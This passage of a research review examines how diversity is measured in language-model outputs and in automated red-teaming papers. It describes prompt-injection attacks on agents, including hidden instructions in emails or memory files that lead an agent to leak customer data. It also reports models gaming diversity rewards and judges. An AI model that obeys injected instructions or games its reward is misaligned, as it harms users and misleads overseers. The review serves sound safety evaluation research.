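Their remedy uses document descriptions rather than a diversity reward. During pretraining, they put a short description of each document's topic and content before its text, so the model learns to write a description first. During fine-tuning, they train the model on the replies but not on the descriptions, which should keep the choice of topic as broad as it was after pretraining. In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between the base model and the fine-tuned one.

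### Similar answers within and between models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 responses from each finished model to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. In 79% of model-request pairs, the responses had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

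A similarity of 0.8 means little without a comparison. Randomly paired responses to different requests had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but these pairs don't share a topic, and Jiang and colleagues say in the current version of their paper that this comparison is only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, pairing responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but not all of it, because the original same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

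The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, responses from 25 models form two prominent regions, one for time as a river and one for time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new responses from 15 models and had a language model label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%, which made the weaver less common than either a sculptor or a pickpocket. In a set of responses from the original study, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. So the responses were even more concentrated on one idea than the map suggests, but they also included many rare alternatives that the map doesn't show.

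The number of rare alternatives depends on what counts as an answer. Some responses offered several metaphors to choose from. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 with these responses included, and 1.9 among responses that committed to one metaphor.

The similarity scores don't show that training caused the narrowness, because Jiang and colleagues did not compare the models with their base versions. They also had no human answers to the same requests. Tieman and Markou found almost no link between embedding distance and shared wrong answers, so similarity between models doesn't mean they will make the same mistakes.

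If rare alternatives already appear under an ordinary prompt, a different prompt may be enough to produce them more often. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raised embedding diversity. Jiang and colleagues think training is also an important part of the solution, because users would then get varied answers without doing anything.

### Different ways to solve a problem

Mathematics offers a stricter test of whether training narrows what a model does, because a checker can set aside wrong answers and compare only the correct solutions. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) defines two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

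- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the way the solution sets up the problem, such as introducing an auxiliary function or substituting directly
- the viewpoint, such as treating a figure through coordinates or through its geometric properties

To test the definition, the researchers prepared 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems. For each problem, they judged two pairs to use the same approach and two to use different approaches. Two annotators from a group of 17 then labelled each pair. They agreed on 80% of the pairs, where guessing would give about 50%, and the researchers settled the rest. Agreement was 91% in intermediate algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so even people with technical degrees often find it unclear whether two solutions use the same approach.

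Word-pair overlap and embedding distance often disagreed with these labels. The researchers identified two confounds. The first is shared scaffolding, the text that most correct solutions to a problem contain whatever their approach, such as the restated conditions and the answer format. On their measure, a typical problem's solutions had about 61% of their words in common. Both metrics were much worse at separating approaches when this overlap was high.

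The second confound is paraphrase, which has the opposite effect of scaffolding and makes solutions with the same approach look different. The researchers had a model rewrite solutions without changing the approach, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. Small changes like this pushed solutions with the same approach further apart than original solutions with different approaches.

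For larger tests, the researchers had GPT-5.2 sort correct solutions into approaches. Its judgements matched the human reference labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It disagreed with the labels on two of the 64 pairs where both annotators had agreed, and on ten of the 16 where they had not. The judge is therefore reliable on clear cases, but its counts depend on how it classifies cases that people also find hard to classify. The researchers told it to merge doubtful cases, because earlier versions split solutions over notation and formatting.

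The researchers then tested five existing measures on pairs of sets, each containing four solutions. One set always had one more approach than the other, and a good measure should give it the higher score. The test had three tiers:

| Tier | Approaches in the less diverse set | Approaches in the more diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |

The measures covered wording, embeddings, equations and reasoning steps. All were reasonably accurate in the first tier and much less accurate in the second and third. They usually distinguish one approach from two but are poor at detecting a third or fourth. Because GPT-5.2 assigned the approaches, some of the apparent errors in the harder tiers may be GPT-5.2's.

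Varying the approach can also improve accuracy. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the most common answer counted as its final answer. Accuracy was 58.1% when all 16 solutions followed one suggested approach and 64.9% when they covered four.

### Diversity rewards in mathematics

The researchers then trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with four methods. The ordinary one, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is a form of reinforcement learning that compares each solution's score with the average for a group of solutions to the same problem. The score here depends only on whether the answer is correct. The other three methods also reward diversity. DQO rewards solutions whose embeddings are spread out, DIVER-TD rewards solutions that share few word sequences, and DIVER-ED rewards solutions with equations the others lack.

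To compare the results, the researchers estimated how many different approaches 16 correct solutions would contain on average. They sampled 64 solutions to each problem, kept the M correct ones and had the judge sort them. If approach i accounts for nᵢ of the correct solutions, the estimate is

Expected approaches in 16 = Σ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, 16) / C(M, 16)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each term is the chance that a random draw of 16 includes approach i at least once. If 64 correct solutions divide into groups of 60, 3 and 1, the three chances are 1, 0.58 and 0.25, which add up to a score of about 1.8. The score therefore depends on both how many approaches a model uses and how often it uses the rarer ones.

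The table gives the scores for 150 problems. The 3B model has about 3 billion parameters and the 7B model about 7 billion.

| Training | 3B, main run | 3B, average of three runs | 3B, main run with Claude as judge | 7B, main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.302 | – | 2.129 | 1.956 |
| GRPO | 1.786 | 1.707 | 1.791 | 1.761 |
| DQO | 1.853 | 1.690 | 1.766 | 1.508 |
| DIVER-TD | 1.519 | 1.613 | 1.756 | 1.524 |
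| DIVER-ED | 1.884 | 1.753 | 1.712 | 1.573 |

Every trained model used fewer approaches than its base model. In the main runs, four of the six models trained for diversity also scored below ordinary GRPO. The exceptions were DQO and DIVER-ED on the smaller model, but neither result is robust. Over three runs, only DIVER-ED stayed above GRPO, by 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.12. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, both fell below GRPO. After twice as much training, DQO was ahead again, at 1.59 against 1.45, but its solutions were less accurate. These results don't show that a diversity reward reliably preserved approaches.

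The rewards did preserve the diversity they measured. Between training steps 25 and 100, solutions under DIVER-TD came to share fewer word sequences. About 81% of that drop in overlap came from solutions with the same approach becoming less alike in wording.

These scores cover only correct solutions to problems that every version of the 3B model, including the base model, solved in at least 16 of 64 attempts. They leave out any variety that comes from solving more problems. GRPO raised the 3B model's accuracy on olympiad problems from 15% to 28%, so a user who takes a fixed number of samples might still see more correct approaches. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in programs, where valid outputs became more repetitive but the total number of different ones also rose.

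### Training against a judge

Rewards for varied wording and equations may miss differences in approach, so the researchers also tried rewarding different approaches directly. During training, a smaller judge, Qwen3.5-35B, sorted the correct solutions to each problem into groups by approach. In one version, each solution in a group of n received a diversity reward of 1/√n. Eight correct solutions would receive a total of 2.8 if the judge put them all in one group, 4 if it found two groups of four, and 8 if it put each in its own group.

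A model can increase this reward by using more approaches or by writing one approach in ways that the judge mistakes for several. Training strengthens whichever raises the reward. To tell the two apart, the researchers also measured diversity with GPT-5.2, which was not used in training.

| 3B model | GPT-5.2 (not used in training) | Qwen (used in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.302 | 2.031 |
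| GRPO | 1.786 | 1.702 |
| Judge reward, 1/√n | 1.426 | 1.657 |
| Judge reward, smoothed 1/√n | 1.499 | 1.786 |
| Judge reward, 1/n | 1.492 | 1.708 |

Qwen counted fewer approaches than GPT-5.2 for the base model and for GRPO, but more for all three models trained on Qwen's judgements. With the 1/√n reward, the score fell by 18% with Qwen as judge and by 38% with GPT-5.2 as judge. The researchers conclude that the model exploited Qwen's preferences without broadening its approaches.

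Qwen rated the three models about the same as GRPO, so the exploitation didn't produce a high score even with that judge. The evidence of exploitation is the reversal between the judges and the low scores from GPT-5.2, which are well below the range of the repeated GRPO runs. A developer who looked only at Qwen's scores would have concluded that the reward made little difference, but according to GPT-5.2, the independent judge, it made the narrowing worse. The experiment used one small model, so the result may not hold for larger models or stronger judges.

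### Rewarding classes of meaning

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Darling, a method that rewards differences in meaning between replies to ordinary requests, with apparently much better results. The model writes eight replies to each prompt, and a classifier decides which pairs are equivalent. A reply's diversity is the share of the other replies that differ from it. If two of four jokes use the same pun and the other two are unlike any of the others, the first two each have a diversity of 2/3 and the other two each have a diversity of 1. The reward is a quality score multiplied by the rescaled diversity, so a bad reply gets little reward however unusual it is.

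The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested them on NoveltyBench, which counts functionally different replies. The table shows the number of distinct replies out of ten and the share of four-word sequences that were distinct.

| Training | 8B, distinct replies | 8B, distinct sequences | 70B, distinct replies | 70B, distinct sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
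| Starting model | 5.28 | 93.9% | 2.95 | 91.7% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 92.8% | 2.31 | 94.6% |
| Darling | 5.49 | 96.0% | 4.26 | 95.3% |

Ordinary GRPO cut the smaller model's distinct replies by more than half while barely changing its wording score. In the larger model, distinct replies fell while the wording score rose. A developer who tracked only word sequences would have missed the loss in the smaller model and seen the larger model's result as an improvement.

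Darling restored the smaller model's variety roughly to its starting level and raised the larger model's well above it. GPT-4o also judged the trained models' replies better than those from models trained with GRPO. Some of the gain in variety came from removing a step in GRPO. That step divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies tiny differences between similar scores. With the step left in, the diversity reward gave the smaller model 3.35 distinct replies instead of 5.49. Removing the step without adding a diversity reward gave 2.28, so the method needed both changes.

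The researchers also tried rewarding distinct four-word sequences, which gave the smaller model 3.59 distinct replies, more than with GRPO but fewer than with Darling. On mathematics problems, the model often exploited the reward by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was.

The main weakness of the NoveltyBench result is that the training classifier and the benchmark's classifier were trained on the same human labels. They probably share some mistakes, so a model that learned to exploit the training classifier's mistakes might also inflate its score on the benchmark. This is a serious possibility because the benchmark's classifier is known to be highly sensitive to paraphrasing.

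One published example shows both real variety and padding. The user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and doesn't want to hear the whole thought process. The starting 70B model answers "Amazon" four times. After Darling training, it suggests Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and then Bellroy again. The shops are more varied, but each suggestion now comes with a long justification that the user had asked not to hear. The researchers count the different reasons for choosing Bellroy as a meaningful difference.

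Mathematics provides more independent evidence, because a program checks the answers. Given 128 attempts per problem, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 61% of competition problems after Darling training, compared with 53% after GRPO and 50% before either kind of training. Darling therefore made some correct answers easier to reach, but the model may have carried out the same approaches more accurately rather than used more of them. Counting the approaches among its correct solutions would help to show which happened.

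Showing that Darling widened behaviour would require a judge independent of the training labels, preferably people who didn't know which model wrote each reply. It would also require comparing the trained model with the starting model, because Darling may have beaten GRPO only by narrowing behaviour less, as the smaller model's results suggest.

Training may produce new kinds of reply, or it may only make rare ones more common. Ten samples from the starting model are too few to tell which, because they would probably miss a kind of reply that it gives once in 1,000 attempts. If that kind of reply appears in a sample of several thousand, training has only made an existing behaviour more common. That may be all a user needs, but it is a weaker result than a new behaviour.

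The labels would also have to describe behaviour rather than content. Whether the model names one shop or three, it complies with the request in the same way.

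## What do red-teaming papers count as a different attack?

A program that learns to attack a language model tends to find an attack that works and repeat it. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes automated red teamers as often either repeating known strategies or producing a range of new attacks that don't work. Many researchers therefore report the diversity or coverage of their attacks alongside the success rate, but they differ in what they count as a different attack.

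Some papers compare the text of the attacks. Curiosity-driven red teaming (Hong and colleagues, 2024) rewards a program for writing attacks that use new words and are far from earlier attacks in embedding space. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) revised that reward. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) changed the embedding distance to focus on an attack's style. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) counts the words that attacks share.

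Other papers define categories before the search and count those in which an attack has worked. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan et al., 2024) uses a grid of risk categories and attack styles. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) uses a similar grid for AI agents, and *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra et al., 2026) counts combinations of three properties.

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses a published taxonomy of attack techniques to label the successful attacks of several programs after the search has ended.

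| System | What it compares | Measure | Claim | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven red teaming | Texts of attacks | Shared word sequences and average embedding distance from earlier attacks | More variety than rewarding success alone | Whether the attacks use different tactics |
| Rainbow Teaming | Pairs of risk category and attack style | Filled cells in a grid | Aims for an attack in every cell | Whether the grid has the right categories |
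| DiveR-CT, by Zhao and colleagues | Texts of successful attacks | Self-BLEU, embedding distance and two Vendi scores | More variety than the curiosity reward at similar success rates | How many kinds of attack there are |
| Method of Beutel and colleagues | Whole attacks, and their style alone | Embedding distance | More varied styles with a high success rate | Whether the attacks achieve their different goals |
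| PersonaTeaming, by Deng and colleagues | Words in attacks | Self-BLEU on single words | More successes without less variety | Whether new vocabulary means a new attack |
| AutoRedClaw, by Li and colleagues | Pairs of risk category and strategy | Filled cells out of 108 | Over 95 cells in one stage of attack and over 65 in the other | Whether attacks match their cells, and how often they work |
| ASPIRE, by He and colleagues | Combinations of consequence, method and environment | Number of combinations with a success | Up to 96 unique vulnerabilities | How many separate weaknesses cause them |
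| AutoPI, by Damianakis and Psounis | Ways of constructing an attack | Share of a taxonomy with a success | 31 of 34 techniques | Whether another taxonomy would give the same ranking |

The first four systems attacked older models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, so their success rates are weak evidence about current models. Newer papers still use these systems' measures.

### Distance from earlier attacks

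In 2022, Perez and colleagues introduced a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a red-teaming model, rewarding it for drawing unsafe replies from another model. When Zhao and colleagues tested this method, 88.5% of the attacks succeeded, but the successful ones were nearly identical, with a mean pairwise distance of 0.03. Curiosity-driven red teaming succeeded 86.8% of the time, and its successful attacks were more varied, with a mean distance of 0.36.

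The curiosity reward becomes worse at discouraging repeated attacks as training goes on. Part of the reward depends on a new attack's average distance from all earlier ones, and one attack barely changes an average over a long history. Suppose a program has written 1,000 attacks and then finds one that is 0.9 away from all of them. After it has written that attack 100 times, another copy still has an average distance of 0.82, so the program can keep earning most of that part of the reward for an attack that is no longer new.

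DiveR-CT instead averages the distance to the 16 most similar earlier attacks. In the same example, the distance for another copy falls to zero once the history contains 16 copies. Zhao and colleagues also tried DiveR-CT with the distance to the whole history. This raised the mean pairwise distance from 0.391 to 0.411 but lowered the three other diversity scores, including the embedding-based Vendi score, which fell from 0.123 to 0.117. (They must have rescaled their Vendi scores, because an ordinary one is never below 1.) The differences are small compared with the variation over three runs, but they fit a familiar pattern in which rewarding one measure improves only that measure.

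DiveR-CT also stops pushing for more harmful replies once an attack passes a set threshold. A lower threshold lets it write more varied attacks. Its word-based diversity score, where higher means more varied, was 0.75 at a success rate of 87% and 0.84 at 49%. Diversity scores are therefore hard to compare unless the success rates are similar, so Zhao and colleagues grouped their results by success rate.

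Their four scores only compare a program's attacks with each other, so none of them can show that a whole subject is missing. When Zhao and colleagues changed the classifier that decided which replies were unsafe, DiveR-CT began to find attacks related to cybersecurity. These had not appeared in the main experiments, despite the high diversity scores.

PersonaTeaming shows what a measure based on single words can miss. It extends RainbowPlus, a successor to Rainbow Teaming, by rewriting attacks from the point of view of invented people, some of them red-teaming experts and others ordinary users. The diversity score is 1 minus Self-BLEU on single words. The table gives averages over six target models for personas that a language model generated.

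| Method | Success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| With invented experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| With invented ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Invented users raised the diversity score most but hardly changed the success rate. Deng and colleagues suggest that details such as age, job and daily routine add new words and settings without making an attack more likely to work. More varied prompts need not reveal more failures, just as the differently worded café requests all got the breakfast story. The score can also be too low. Using one fixed expert for every attack lowered it to between 0.55 and 0.58, partly because all the attacks then contained words associated with that expert.

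Diversity scores also depend on which attacks they include. Zhao and colleagues measured diversity only among successful attacks. Deng and colleagues describe their score as covering the rewritten prompts, without limiting it to those that succeeded. With success rates of 15% to 22%, a score for all the prompts would mostly reflect failed attacks.

### Why Beutel and colleagues changed the measure

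Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI found that attacks from a model trained with the curiosity reward scored as diverse on standard metrics but were "fairly uniform to the human eye". Attacks with different goals often followed the same pattern, so two attacks could be far apart in embedding distance when only their subject differed. The red-teaming model could also raise its score by adding arbitrary text, so the researchers penalised long attacks.

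To separate style from goal, they removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal. They embedded an example attack for each goal, found the directions that these embeddings span, and subtracted the part of every new attack's embedding that lay in those directions:

Style embedding = φ(p) − φ(p)P

Here φ(p) is the embedding of attack p, and P is the matrix that projects an embedding onto the goal directions. A new attack's diversity reward is based on 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between its style embedding and that of any earlier attempt at the same goal.

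Suppose an embedding has only three numbers, the first two for the goal and the third for the style. One attack asks for a fake review and has the embedding (1, 0, 1). Another asks for the café owner's address in the same style and has the embedding (0, 1, 1). Their cosine distance is 0.5. Setting the goal numbers to zero makes both embeddings (0, 0, 1) and the distance 0. Real embeddings don't separate goal from style this neatly, and anything the goal examples fail to capture remains and counts as style, including padding and incidental details.

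The table shows the main results for attacks meant to draw unsafe replies from GPT-4 Turbo. The first row gives results for an untrained model that received one example. Multi-step training has the model make several attempts at each goal and rewards it for making them different.

| Method | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
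| Curiosity reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Multi-step training, overall diversity | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Multi-step training, style diversity | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Each version of multi-step training did better on the measure it was trained to increase, so the reward worked as intended. The style measure still may not match what people would call a different tactic, so the researchers also read examples, but they did not report a formal study with human raters.

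The success rates come from a general classifier of unsafe text. Beutel and colleagues also checked whether the replies achieved the goals assigned to the attacks, and by that measure both multi-step methods succeeded only 3% of the time. The red-teaming model had learned to elicit replies that the classifier flagged as unsafe, largely regardless of the assigned goal. The long list of goals therefore did not produce an equally wide range of failures.

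### Filled cells in a grid

Rainbow Teaming avoids some of these problems by sorting attacks into a grid, where extra words do not create a new category. Each cell is a combination of a risk category and an attack style, and the method looks for an attack for every cell. Coverage is the share of cells filled. With two risk categories and two styles, finding attacks for three of the four combinations gives 75% coverage. A cell with 100 successful attacks counts the same as a cell with one.

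AutoRedClaw applies this idea to agents that keep their instructions, memories and skills in files and reload them for later tasks. It tests two stages of attack separately. The first test is whether outside material can get malicious text into the agent's files. The second is whether malicious text already in the files makes the agent do something harmful. The grid combines nine risk categories, such as stealing passwords or destroying data, with 12 strategies, which makes 108 cells. The program records which combinations have few cases and targets those next.

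Within the first 500 successful attacks, Li and colleagues filled more than 65 of the grid's 108 cells (at least 60%) in the first stage and more than 95 (at least 88%) in the second. For comparison, 300 successes spread at random over the grid would fill about 101 cells. Li and colleagues say that an unguided generator tends to repeat a few familiar combinations, so a spread close to random may already be an improvement. Running the same count on an unguided generator would show how large any improvement is.

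The labels may also be wrong. AutoRedClaw chooses a cell before it writes an attack. Li and colleagues then check that the case has a usable test of success, that the agent will come across the attack, that the harm has not already happened, and that the attack works on a trial agent. None of these checks tests whether the finished attack still uses the assigned strategy. Damianakis and Psounis did check this for AutoPI. A language model that was not told which technique each attack was meant to use found the intended technique in only 78% of 132 successful attacks.

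One weakness can also cause failures in many cells. In AutoRedClaw's second stage, the malicious text is in files that the agent loads automatically. An agent that trusted those files completely could fail in all 108 cells for the same reason, and a developer might fix all of those failures with one change.

Counting filled cells doesn't show how often attacks work either. In the first stage, attacks on an agent called NemoClaw succeeded 48.7% of the time overall, but 83.3% when the aim was destruction. Reporting the success rate for each row and column would show this difference.

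### Success rates and unique vulnerabilities

ASPIRE concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. It describes each test by its consequence, its method and the environment in which the agent meets the hidden text. It counts a combination of these three as a unique vulnerability if at least one test of that combination succeeds. A test succeeds only if the consequence occurs and the record of the agent's actions links it to the hidden text.

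Suppose the café's booking agent reads the same kind of hidden instruction in an email, a calendar entry and a review, and each time sends the customer list to a stranger. ASPIRE would count three unique vulnerabilities, although the method and the consequence are the same. That count is useful if each source needs its own protection, but it overstates the number of separate problems if one change would fix all three.

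One part of ASPIRE tries untested combinations, and the other repeats and extends promising ones. He et al. tested each part alone on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates tasks in areas such as banking and travel.

| Version | Success rate per test | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The exploit-only search had the higher success rate of the two but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities, partly because it could use only candidates that ASPIRE had identified before testing began. Comparing the two searches by success rate alone would still have favored the one that found far fewer vulnerabilities. Using both parts gave the highest success rate and found the most vulnerabilities, so a broader search does not have to lower the success rate.

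Defences can also rank differently by attack success rate than by the share of unique vulnerabilities they remove. He et al. tested three defences on AgentDojo. PI-Guard lowered the success rate most, from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON lowered it only to 51.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis, who discuss these results, report that MELON removed 18.8% of the unique vulnerabilities and PI-Guard removed 12.5%. None of the three defences reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

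### How evenly the vulnerabilities are spread

A count of combinations measures variety but not balance. He and colleagues measure balance in two ways, using pₖ for the share of unique vulnerabilities in category k and K for the number of categories:

Gini–Simpson index = 1 − Σ pₖ²

Normalised entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln K

The Gini–Simpson index is the chance that two vulnerabilities, drawn at random with replacement, belong to different categories. Normalised entropy is entropy divided by its highest possible value, so it runs from 0 to 1.

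| Vulnerabilities with each consequence | Gini–Simpson index | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 17, 1, 1, 1 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 17, 3, 0, 0 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

In the second row, the shares are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. Their squares add up to 0.73, so the Gini–Simpson index is 0.27. The third row has lost two rare consequences. This barely changes the index, because squaring makes small shares much smaller, but the entropy falls by more than a quarter. A safety tester who worries about rare consequences would therefore learn more from the entropy. He et al. also give a version of the index that corrects for small samples by not allowing the same vulnerability to be drawn twice, which gives the first row a value of 0.79.

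The entropy depends on which categories K includes. If K included only the two consequences found in the third row, the score would be 0.61 instead of 0.30. This choice could affect comparisons between ASPIRE runs, because ASPIRE generates some of its candidate methods for each target agent instead of taking them all from a fixed list.

Measuring methods and consequences separately showed a difference that one overall score could have hidden. When Gemini 3.7 Flash ran the attacks, the index was 0.67 for methods and 0.74 for consequences. With the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it was 0.66 for methods but 0.48 for consequences. The smaller model spread its successful attacks about as evenly over methods, but those attacks led to a narrower range of harm.

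These indices count each unique vulnerability once, so they don't show whether most successful tests repeated a few of them. They also compare only versions of ASPIRE. The other programs that He and colleagues tested succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, which left too few successes to analyse.

### Labelling attacks after the search

AutoPI also tests prompt injection, but it measures variety in how attackers construct the hidden text. It uses PIAtlas, an earlier taxonomy by the same two researchers, which has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The attack goals come from the benchmark, so covering many techniques means finding many ways to reach those goals rather than many kinds of harm.

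Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three other programs. PIMiner learns a library of strategies in advance, Climbing the Hill trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, and AutoDojo uses a language model to improve attacks on each target. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 label the techniques in the first successful attack on each scenario three times, from the text alone. A technique counted if at least two labellings included it, and one attack could have several techniques.

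The paper tests three versions of AutoPI. The sweep version tries every sub-technique, and the full version also reworks the attempts that fail. The seed version reworks a single attack that comes with the benchmark. The table shows the results on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. The success rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds.

| Attacker | Success rate | Techniques covered, out of 34 | Sub-techniques covered, out of 132 |
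|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own attack | 10.4% | 5 | 5 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% on three of four task groups | 21 | 38 |
| AutoPI, sweep | 24.4% | 26 | 54 |
| AutoPI, full | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |
| AutoPI, seed | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |

The full version of AutoPI covered the most techniques, including six that no other program covered, but Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios. AutoDojo skips the hardest group of tasks. On the three groups it supports, it broke 62.2% of scenarios, compared with 73.6% for the full version, 81.7% for PIMiner, 86.9% for the seed version and 96.9% for Climbing the Hill.

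The success rates come from runs limited to roughly the compute used by the full AutoPI run, except that AutoDojo used about three times its share. The coverage figures come from longer runs in which all three rival programs exceeded their share, so more compute doesn't explain AutoPI's lead in coverage.

Giving one attack several labels can raise coverage, as the first row of the table shows. The benchmark's own attack is a single template in which only the goal changes, but it counts as five techniques from three of the six classes, so a search could cover half the classes with one text.

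The results against Claude Haiku 5.5 are much less certain because few attacks worked. AutoPI broke six of 97 scenarios, while PIMiner and Climbing the Hill broke five each. On the 57 scenarios that AutoDojo supports, AutoPI broke six and AutoDojo four. Damianakis and Psounis describe this as a success rate 20% to 50% higher, but the difference is only one or two scenarios. AutoPI covered five classes, compared with four for Climbing the Hill, two for PIMiner and one for AutoDojo, which the paper reports as 25% to 400% more class-level coverage. One more success by another program could change these percentages considerably.

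### Comparing equal numbers of successes

Coverage tends to rise with the number of successes. An attacker that used ten techniques equally often, one per attack, would show about four of them in five successes and nearly all ten in 50. So that programs with more successes would not have an advantage, Damianakis and Psounis repeatedly drew 98 successes from each program and averaged the number of techniques found in each draw. They chose 98 because the benchmark's own attack succeeded 98 times.

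They also measured diversity without the taxonomy by replacing each attack's goal with a placeholder, embedding the remaining text, and calculating the mean pairwise distance and the Vendi score. The table shows results from the first of two embedding models.

| Attacker | Techniques in 98 successes | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIMiner | 20.4 | 0.45 | 9.7 |
| Climbing the Hill | 16.5 | 0.32 | 5.9 |
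| AutoDojo | 18.9 | 0.26 | 3.4 |
| AutoPI, sweep | 21.3 | 0.43 | 6.7 |
| AutoPI, full | 22.9 | 0.47 | 9.7 |
| AutoPI, seed | 14.9 | 0.41 | 8.0 |

With equal samples, the full version's lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5, so much of the original lead must come from techniques that worked only a few times. These rare techniques may still be valuable because they can reveal weaknesses that common ones miss, but they make the lead sensitive to individual labels.

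Ranking the attackers by embeddings instead of techniques partly changes the order. PIMiner and the full version of AutoPI have the same Vendi score, and the seed version moves from last place to third. With the second embedding model, PIMiner comes first, with a distance of 0.53 and a Vendi score of 13.9. The full version of AutoPI is among three attackers with distances of 0.48 to 0.50 and Vendi scores of 10.6 to 11.8.

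The result also depends on which scenarios the comparison includes. The full version of AutoPI tries the benchmark's own attack first and stops if it works, so about a quarter of its successes use the same template. Without the scenarios that this attack breaks, and with 132 successes per program, AutoPI covered 26.0 techniques and PIMiner 20.8. AutoPI also had the highest distance and Vendi score with both embedding models. This comparison is a fairer test of the attacks that AutoPI writes itself, but the first one covers everything that a user of the program would receive.

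On a smaller benchmark, IPI Arena, the ranking by number of techniques reversed. In samples of eight successes, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques, Climbing the Hill 13.5 and the full version of AutoPI 8.8. Each PIMiner attack combined about five techniques, compared with fewer than two for AutoPI, which makes a large difference in such a small sample. When the researchers cut the AgentDojo samples to eight successes, PIMiner led there too, and AutoPI led only in samples of 60 or more. Comparing samples of equal size is fairer than comparing all successes, but the ranking can still depend on the size chosen.

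### Searching and scoring with one taxonomy

AutoPI uses the PIAtlas list to decide what to try, and the researchers then measure its coverage against the same list. This gives AutoPI an advantage in the coverage score.

Suppose one program writes café reviews by working through a list of meals, and produces one each for breakfast, lunch and dinner, all about a birthday. Another writes three breakfast reviews, one each about a birthday, a first date and a business meeting. If we classify the reviews by meal, the first program covers three categories and the second covers only one. Classifying them by occasion reverses the counts, so more accurate labels would not settle which program is more diverse.

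Damianakis and Psounis rule out the simplest form of circularity, in which a program is credited with a technique just because it was supposed to use it. The labelling model wasn't shown the intended technique or the program's name, and it often chose a different technique. Only about 3% of the attacks from the sweep repeated one of the taxonomy's examples with a new goal. But AutoPI wrote its attacks from the same definitions that the labelling model used, which may have made its techniques easier to recognise than those of other programs.

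The labelling had other limits. One of the two researchers settled the disagreements in the labels used to check the labelling's accuracy. The labelling model's safety filter also blocked some requests, which excluded 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios and 5% of Climbing the Hill's on AgentDojo, so those programs may have covered slightly more than the results show.

Using equal sample sizes controls for the number of successes, but the results still depend on the choice of taxonomy because the researchers counted PIAtlas techniques. Only the embedding comparison avoids those categories, and it supports AutoPI only in part. The first embedding model was the one they had used for PIAtlas, with an instruction to represent rhetorical strategy. The second had no such instruction, and PIMiner led in the full comparison when they used it. That lead doesn't prove that PIMiner's attacks were more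 varied, because embeddings have the weaknesses that Beutel and colleagues found.

The evidence shows only that, on AgentDojo, AutoPI found working attacks in more PIAtlas categories than the other programs did. Damianakis and Psounis have not tested AutoPI with another taxonomy, but they have released the attacks. Researchers who had no part in PIAtlas could label them under a different scheme and see whether AutoPI still covers the most categories.

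## How much unsafe behaviour has testing left unseen?

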